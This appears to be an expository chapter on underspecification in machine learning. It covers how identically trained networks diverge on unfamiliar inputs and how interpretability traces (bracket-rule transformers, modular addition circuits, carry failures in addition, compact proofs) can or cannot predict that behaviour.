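Networks that agree in training and differ beyond it are easy to make. The researcher picks two rules, builds a training set on which both give the same answers, and trains the same kind of network on it many times, changing only incidental details such as the random starting weights. Testing each network on inputs where the rules disagree then shows which rule it follows. The translation system whose training examples included only male doctors would suit this kind of experiment. Someone could train it a hundred times and give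 each copy a sentence about a woman who is a doctor.

The first of these experiments used artificial tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, describe one in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them scored above 99% on familiar sequences, but on the unfamiliar test where their accuracy varied most, it ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The experimenters had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data, so the design of the task could explain the spread.

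### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy and colleagues therefore used ordinary English. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

On new pairs from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 and wrong on the same 526.

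The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. When that assumption gave the right answer, the copies averaged 96% accuracy. When it gave the wrong answer, accuracy varied widely between copies, as the table shows (guessing would score 50%).

| Type of sentence pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
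|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer", so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", so the artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised", so the author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge", so the athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
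| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor", so the student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 copies failed on passives, so testing one copy on them would have been enough to predict how the other 99 would do. But on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, one copy's score is of very little use for predicting another's.

Nobody could have predicted this from the test score. Even where accuracy on the line holds, forecasts based on the line would be practically the same for all 100 copies, because the copies have practically the same accuracy on familiar data. Comparing the copies' weights worked better. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies lie in separate basins, which are regions of low-error weights separated by weights with higher error. One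 basin contained copies that used syntax and did relatively well on the overlap examples, and another contained copies that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. Sorting the copies by basin gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by HANS score. This method doesn't require interpreting any weights, but someone must test at least one copy from each basin to find out which basin contains the copies that use syntax.

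### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its current name. A training procedure is underspecified if, even with the design and training data fixed, it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out familiar data. This is a problem when those networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

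D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that are already in the data. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Any network that does as well as possible on such images will use the ink, so someone who inspects the images can predict the fault without seeing the network. Underspecification instead produces faults that differ between networks with the same training. Inspecting the data can reveal at most which of these faults are possible, so finding out which ones a given network has requires testing it from outside or examining its internals.

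Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average, so early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers separately. Suppose that β is 0.3 and D is 10, or that β is 0.6 and D is 2.5. Infections grow at 0.2 per day in both cases, so the early records look identical. At the peak, though, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and about 6% in the second. (The figures are chosen for illustration. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart.)

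"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of a ResNet image classifier, trained identically except for the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

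On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy hardly varied between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But two copies gave different answers to 50.9% of the images on average, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes. One copy's answer to a particular ObjectNet photograph is therefore a poor guide to another's, even though their accuracies are nearly the same.

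Another of their experiments resembles the translation example. They trained 100 BERT models to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a model might rely on whether a profession is mostly male or mostly female. The models relied on this stereotype to different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender leaning for each profession and the actual percentage of women in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

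### Two rules for brackets

These studies showed that networks trained identically can learn different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers can tell which rule a network has learnt by observing its internals only on familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets.

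Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing brackets. For a string of n symbols, the two rules are:

- Equal-count: accept if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: accept if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The nested rule is the usual one for brackets, since it forbids closing a bracket before anyone has opened it. The string "())(" separates the two:

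| Position j | Symbol | o(j) | c(j) | Is o(j) ≥ c(j)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | No |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | Yes |

A network that counts brackets accepts the string because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but a network that checks nesting rejects it because the third symbol is a closing bracket with no open bracket to match.

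Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "()))". The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings of a kind absent from training, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. Li and colleagues scored rejection as correct, so a network that only counts brackets gets 0% and one that checks nesting perfectly gets 100%.

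The networks had one, two or three layers, each with two or four attention heads. They also differed in weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. For each combination of settings, the researchers trained 15 networks with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their OOD answers, they found a cluster that counted, a cluster that leaned towards nesting, and a small third cluster that followed neither rule. They take this as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. The scores support this view better for counting than for nesting. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, but only 28 scored 90% or more, and only three rejected every improper string. The scores of three-layer networks were spread over almost the whole range. Many of the "nested"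 networks therefore only approximate the rule, so the rule would not predict all of their answers.

The third cluster, which was unexpected, contained 18 one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay. They accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, so they would accept "())(" and reject "))((". This rule would get only about 75% of the familiar strings right, because half of the invalid ones also begin with an opening bracket. The networks scored at least 99% on the familiar strings, so they must have used something else there.

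Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the network later learnt to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Saved snapshots offer some support, because many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting, as expected if weight decay removes unused machinery. But the researchers did not trace the leftover circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. In networks that kept the first-symbol rule, it determined nearly every output on unfamiliar strings but could not be detected from the outputs on familiar ones.

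### Signs in the attention patterns

Each attention layer contains several heads. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigned from the end-of-string marker, where the network outputs its answer.

They call a symbol a violation if it is at a position where c(j) exceeds o(j), like the third symbol of "())(". A head tracks violations on a string if its weights on the violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on the other symbols. For this string, invented weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 on the four symbols would qualify, and so would 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3. A *hierarchical head* is one that tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings containing both violations and other symbols.

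Valid familiar strings contain no violations, so the researchers identified these heads using only strings that both rules reject. A network that only counts doesn't need to locate the violations, so if a head marks them, the network probably represents nesting.

Networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings were expected to follow the nested rule on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the improper strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so checking for one would miss them. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learnt nesting.

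Li and colleagues also compared the head with two other predictors on networks they had set aside. One used 15 general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight and the share on the last tenth of the string. The other used only the network's depth, width and weight decay, and no internals. The table gives each predictor's AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | New networks, settings seen before | New networks, unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
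|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already studied networks with the same settings can therefore forecast the rule best from the settings. When the settings are new, the internals help, but the forecasts are only moderately good. The general statistics did slightly better than the head, even though they don't measure violations. The advantage of the interpreted head is that a person who sees it marking violations can guess that the network checks nesting, whereas a classifier built on general statistics must learn from other networks which values go with which rule.

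The second test was closer to natural language. It used 79 transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn English statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so moving the first auxiliary to the front and moving the main one produce the same question. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

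Here the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of the familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had one, and 76% of those favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences. Guessing "main auxiliary" for every network would have been right almost as often, because the published figures imply that about 53 of the 79, or 67%, favoured it overall. The head still helps with prediction, since only about 40% of the networks without one favoured the main auxiliary. The AUC was 0.76, again well short of perfect prediction.

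### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

The results so far show only that the heads predict the bracket networks' OOD answers. To test whether the heads also help produce those answers, Li and colleagues overwrote the attention weights so that every head attended equally to all earlier tokens, and measured how the answers changed.

The effect of the ablation depended on how a head tracked violations. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on the violations. The ablation made networks with these heads reject fewer improper strings, as one would expect if the heads help to check nesting. Sign-matching heads favour the violations only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise favour the remaining symbols. Networks with these heads rejected more improper strings after the ablation. Sign-matching heads are therefore correlated with the nested rule across the population,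 yet seem to interfere with it. The result was the same when the researchers ablated heads one at a time or replaced each attention pattern with its average.

The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified the same heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did to make the forecast, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The difference arises partly because heads change roles. Every improper string in the test ends with equal counts, so its last symbol is never a violation and a sign-matching head should favour the other symbols. But a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured the violations, so a description that fits these heads on every familiar string is wrong about their behaviour on the improper ones.

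The effects of ablations on familiar strings were a poor guide to their effects on unfamiliar ones. Overwriting the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it changed many networks' OOD accuracy substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a researcher who ablates a component and sees no change on familiar data may be badly wrong to conclude that the component doesn't matter on unfamiliar data. The larger network in the earlier theoretical example, which computed f and g in separate branches, had the same weakness.

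In the question-forming networks, by contrast, ablating the predictive heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, and every network kept its perfect score on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that what predicts a network's behavior can differ in this way from what causes it, without claiming that it usually does.

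### Must a good predictor be a cause?

The bracket experiment began as a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), which challenged the idea that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour. In the later paper, the researchers explain their position through an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the things a theory names, such as quarks, exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists require only that the theory predict what we observe. Li and colleagues are instrumentalists about networks. If treating a network as hierarchical lets us predict its answers, they consider that enough, whichever component produces those answers. They point out that geneticists linked red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation, and that editing a single gene can give misleading results because the edit may disturb unrelated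 processes in the cell.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the realist side and warns that an explanation that only correlates with behaviour may be plausible but unfounded.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a more practical case for studying causes. Using a model's refusals as the example, they separate three questions: whether certain activations correlate with refusal, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, and whether the model would have refused a particular jailbroken prompt had the activations been different. Evidence that answers one question doesn't establish the answer to the next. They also say that if changing the activations produces more refusals, this supports a claim only about the conditions tested and doesn't show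 that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.

That last point counts against careless causal claims as much as careless correlational ones, as the 0.24 correlation illustrates. Joshi and colleagues' more telling argument is that a correlation may not carry over to new conditions, because a third factor may produce both sides of it and the correlation may disappear when that factor changes. Depth and weight decay affected which rule the bracket networks learnt, and hierarchical heads appeared only in networks with more than one layer, so some of the link between heads and rules may come from the training settings. That would explain the fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen settings, although a good part of the link survives.

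The right standard depends on what the prediction is for. Someone choosing between bracket networks can use sign-matching heads to predict which networks will follow the nested rule, without needing to know what the heads do. But removing those heads from a network because they correlate with the rule may strengthen the rule instead of stopping it. The two standards may agree more often than the bracket networks suggest. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that the most robust features for predicting whether a language model is correct were those with a distinctive causal role.

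The instrumentalist method is hard to use in practice because it needs many models whose OOD behaviour is already known. Li and colleagues had 270 networks, two candidate rules and a test that distinguishes between the rules. Running a new network on that test is a better way to find out which rule it follows than examining any attention head, so the experiment is a proof of concept and not yet a useful way to forecast behaviour. The developer of a large language model usually has one model, no list of candidate rules and no such test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable structure will be harder to find outside synthetic tasks, and that individual heads matter less in larger models.

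Chou and colleagues' geometric markers also worked on public networks with quite different training recipes, which offers some hope that signs found in one population of networks can apply to another. In their theory, clouds of points with fewer effective dimensions make familiar classes easier to separate, other things being equal. Yet low dimension was a warning sign of poor performance on new classes, so a property that looks like an advantage on familiar data can predict worse results on other data.

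### Explanations that hold only on familiar inputs

A researcher with a single network usually explains it by simplifying it. An attention head's computations may involve dozens of dimensions, so the researcher keeps the few that vary most, plots them, and describes what they seem to encode. This amounts to replacing the network with a simpler one. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simpler network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

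In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The networks had to predict the type of the next closing bracket when its partner was at least 10 positions back. The first attention layer seemed to compute how deep each bracket was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

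The second layer sets its attention by comparing two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to the few directions in which they varied most. With only four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. Using it to forecast the original's behavior would have predicted errors that the original did not make. A version with eight directions likewise failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

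Their analysis indicates that the simplification kept the strongest directions, which captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. These facts were often enough for familiar strings, but on unfamiliar strings the original also relied on finer distinctions, which the simplification dropped because they varied less. Fitting the simplification to unfamiliar data as well might help, but it could still drop features that matter a great deal yet account for little of the variation.

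Another simplification made the opposite error. In the original, the second layer gave most of its weight to one bracket and a little to others. Friedman and colleagues gave all of the weight to the top bracket. The simplified version matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements, but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. At those depths, the original often gave the most weight to the right bracket but too much to the others. So an explanation that had passed one OOD test overestimated the network on a different kind of unfamiliar input.

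The researchers repeated the first kind of simplification on four-layer transformers trained to complete Java code, changing one head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest for tasks that require precision, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. One head seemed to do much of this copying. Simplifying it left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on the other languages.

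These are small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to large models. But in large models too, an explanation that reproduces a network's behaviour on familiar data contains what the network needs for that data, and may leave out what it needs elsewhere. The network may do better or worse on unfamiliar data than the explanation predicts, so trusting it a little less than the explanation suggests would not correct the error. Neuroscientists had a similar experience with the retina, which they long studied using simple bars and grids. When they used natural scenes, they found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, a function that bars and grids could not have revealed.

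*Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that the circuits found by existing methods fail to generalise to out-of-distribution data. It proposes a method for finding provably stable circuits that leaves out components that are not robustly necessary. The resulting circuits improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 56% while using up to 41% fewer neurons, so at least some of the components included by older methods were specific to the data those methods were given.

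The usual scores may not even rank circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size and finds cases in which the standard intervention-based measure of faithfulness gives a higher score to the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well on held-out data. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that circuits identified by hand, and most of those found automatically, mainly preserve the model's correct answers and do not adequately account for its mistakes. This seriously limits their use for forecasting, because a circuit that reproduces only the model's successes will predict success on inputs where the model fails.

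## Small networks traced completely

A complete trace of a network should cover everything the network needs on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a partial explanation can miss some of it. Researchers have fully or almost fully traced a few small networks, most of which do arithmetic. Such a trace is worth the effort if it lets researchers predict something they could not have found more easily by running the network.

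### Addition on a circle

Bushnaq gave one example of a network whose real algorithm someone had probably found, a network that does modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions in training and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

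The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. According to the trace, it then works as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers, places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does this by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). The whole number k is the circle's frequency. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
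2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles on each circle by means of the product identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This equals 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the results from the five circles and returns the c with the highest total.

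If a = 50 and b = 80, their ordinary sum is 130, so the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. On the circle with k = 14, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a turn. The number 50 is therefore at 700/113 of a turn, which is six full turns plus 22/113, and the number 80 is at 103/113 after its full turns are removed. The cosines of these two angles are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, and the second gives 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 = 0.618. These are the coordinates of the point at 12/113 of a turn, which is the position of 17.

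One circle is not enough to distinguish 17 from 25 clearly, because 25 lies at 11/113 on the same circle and scores 0.998, almost the same as 17. The other circles separate them. The table weights all five circles equally, although the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

| Possible answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
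| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. To check their account, they replaced these neurons with the formulas, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output significantly raised the network's loss (the error that training reduces). The loss fell by 70% when they kept only those five frequencies, so the parts of the output that the trace left out had slightly worsened the network's predictions.

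The trace also allowed a kind of forecast of the network's later improvement. Early in training, the network memorises the training questions and does badly on all the others. Its test accuracy approaches 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies throughout the training run. It hardly used them for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more to answer the training questions, while its test accuracy stayed poor. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network could do nothing but memorise.

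However, the researchers knew which frequencies to measure only because they had already traced the finished network, and they say they had no way to predict when the improvement would come. The forecast was also about in-distribution inputs, since the test pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers. The network has no symbol for any other number, so it can hardly be tested out of distribution.

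### The same answers from another algorithm

Another network may do the same task with perfect accuracy but work differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Their standard transformer added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock algorithm. In another version, they fixed the attention layer to always give both numbers equal weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but then it averaged the two points.

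The averaging works because, on a clock face, pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and each midpoint lies on the line from the centre to 2. The network therefore only has to find out which line the midpoint is nearest to, like finding the slice of a pizza on which a piece of topping lies. In this Pizza algorithm, each circle gives the possible answer c the score

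|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is the algorithm's weakness. The second is the Clock's score. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 all lie at the centre, though the totals differ. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but on a circle where consecutive numbers are neighbours, the score for two numbers 29 apart shrinks to less than 3% of its maximum. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs nearly opposite.

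Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the formula implies. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the Clock network's was still 100%. No accuracy test could distinguish the two intact networks, but the traces explain why they responded differently to losing the circles.

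Still, an outsider could have told these networks apart without tracing them, if given the numerical score of each answer as well as the answer itself. The Pizza network's score for the correct answer depends strongly on a − b, while the Clock network's does not. Zhong and colleagues use this property to sort networks automatically. Computing it requires only outputs, although discovering what it meant required looking inside the networks.

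They also found that most of the transformers they trained fit neither account. Only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these arrangements unexplained. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports circles in a quite different design, a network that reads its inputs one after another without attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the variety. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that other operations in modular arithmetic would be hard to analyze exactly, partly because some have no known formula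 to look for.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on photographs, is far larger than these arithmetic networks. Nobody has traced all of it, but researchers have worked through the early layers that lead to its curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at a particular orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, they chose these neurons because curves are only a modest step beyond the edges that most image networks detect in their first layer, and because artificial curves are easy to generate for experiments.

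*Curve Circuits* (2021) reports the strictest kind of check on such a trace. The researchers read the algorithm from the trained weights, then wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of a new, untrained network. They showed both networks synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the activations of the handmade detectors approximately matched those of the originals. For this part of InceptionV1, the researchers met Bushnaq's standard of writing the program by hand.

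Synthetic curves are a narrow test, though, as bars and grids were for the retina, and they don't show when the detectors will respond in an unusual photograph. The set of known detectors was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how SAEs filled gaps in it by finding curve detectors that researchers could not see by examining neurons individually. Because of superposition, a neuron-by-neuron trace can be right about every neuron it covers and still miss features.

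### A carry that the network misses

Ordinary addition is the clearest test of whether tracing finds failures that average accuracy hides. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. There are 10 billion such questions, and training used about 1.8 million of them.

People add from right to left, so that they know what to carry. The network has to write its answer from left to right. It must therefore decide on the thousands digit before it has written the hundreds, tens and units. Quirke and Barez found that three attention heads share the work:

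- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, which produces a carry, or to exactly 9, which would pass on a carry from the column to the right.
- The remaining head checks whether the tens digits produce a carry.

The MLP layer then turns the three results into a digit. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe the layer has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not confirm this by experiment.

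On this account, the network computes the carry into each column from only the two columns to its right. That is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units passes through a single column that adds up to 9. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry must pass through two such columns, the tens and the hundreds. The hundreds would pass on a carry, but 4 + 5 in the tens doesn't produce one without the carry from the units, so the network adds nothing to the thousands digit. Following the published pseudocode literally gives 000000 instead of 001000.

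About 1.35% of random five-digit sums contain a chain like this. A column produces a carry with probability 0.45, each of the next two columns adds up to 9 with probability 0.1, and the chain can start in three places. A network that got all of these sums wrong could still score 98.65%, so the fault would barely show in its average accuracy.

The trace may not have predicted this failure, although Quirke and Barez write in their introduction that analysis predicted it and experiments then confirmed it. They identified the difficult questions by analysing addition itself. They first worked out which subtasks any method of adding must perform, sorted the training questions by subtask, and saw in the training curves that the loss stayed high when a carry had to pass through several columns. The trace of the heads came afterwards and explained the failure. A tester who knew how carrying works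 could have found the same fault by trying 999 + 1, and a thousand random sums would include about 13 with such a carry.

The explanation also applied to a second network, which Quirke and Barez trained with a different random seed, a different training algorithm and a slightly different answer format. This network used the same subtasks and had the same weakness. That is evidence that a trace of one network can apply to a similar one, although the Clock and Pizza networks show that it may not.

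A trace may also fail to apply when the design changes. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes later models that sort columns into those that definitely produce a carry, those that definitely don't, and those that might, then resolve the uncertain ones before writing the first digit. The older trace would predict errors that these models don't make. In the two-layer models that Kruthoff studied in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024), the first layer mostly adds the digits, and the second determines where a carry is needed and applies it.

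### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how complete such traces are by turning an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some figure. A good explanation should make the proof short, because it reveals which cases need no separate check, and should bring the guaranteed figure close to the true accuracy.

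Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists. Each network's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, each 40 gets a weight of 1 and the 41 gets 3.4, so the 41 still receives about 53% of the attention.

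There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible lists. The longest proof runs the network on all of them. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right whenever the smaller numbers are all alike, it is also right when they are mixed. This proof only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Any other list passes if all its simplified versions pass, without being run itself. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last.

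| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Check simplified lists | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Check even fewer cases, combining worst cases carefully | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| Check even fewer cases, combining worst cases crudely | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It is perhaps the purest example of what tracing could achieve, because it gives a correct forecast for millions of inputs that nobody has run the network on. Its guarantee covers every input the network can receive, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't matter.

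The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. An ablation may use average values for the omitted parts, but a proof must use the most damaging values possible. In an invented example, two parts of a network contribute +10 and −10 to the right answer on some inputs, and −10 and +10 on others. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that examines the parts separately has to allow for −10 from each, or −20 in all. The careful proof in the table avoids more of this underestimation than the crude one.

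Worst-case guarantees get looser when errors pass through several steps. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, one pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next, so the explanation "larger numbers get more attention" left out very little. But the scores are the product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed the small leftover errors to combine in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude greater than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. Similarly, 100 errors of +1 or −1 usually add up to a total of around 10 in size if their signs are random, but a guarantee that covers every combination of signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to accumulate. This difficulty led the Alignment Research Center, which funded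 their project, to look for heuristic arguments instead of proofs.

Even so, the guarantee is some measure of how faithful an explanation is. The proofs that simplified the attention scores to a single pattern tended to give higher guarantees for networks where that pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long.

### The price of a black box in the middle

Compact proofs also expose a gap in the traces of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that neither team explained how the layer gets from one to the other. Confirming their descriptions requires running the layer on every possible pair of numbers, so a proof built on them saves no computation on that layer. It also gives no reason to expect the same behaviour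 on a pair that nobody has run. The layer might contain something like the extra neuron in the earlier network g, which did nothing on familiar inputs.

Yip and colleagues found an explanation for the Pizza networks. Each neuron in the layer responds most strongly at a certain angle φ, and the angle at which it affects the output is almost exactly twice as large. Adding up all the neurons then approximates the area under a curve by thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with a known value:

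∫ relu[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The real network has only 512 neurons, so its rectangles miss the true area by some amount, which is between 3% and 5% when measured by running every input. From the explanation alone, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error is no more than 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, so the explanation justifies much less confidence than the network deserves. The bound is loose because they know that the gaps and overlaps between rectangles partly cancel, but not how to calculate this with little computation, so the proof has to count them as if they all added up.

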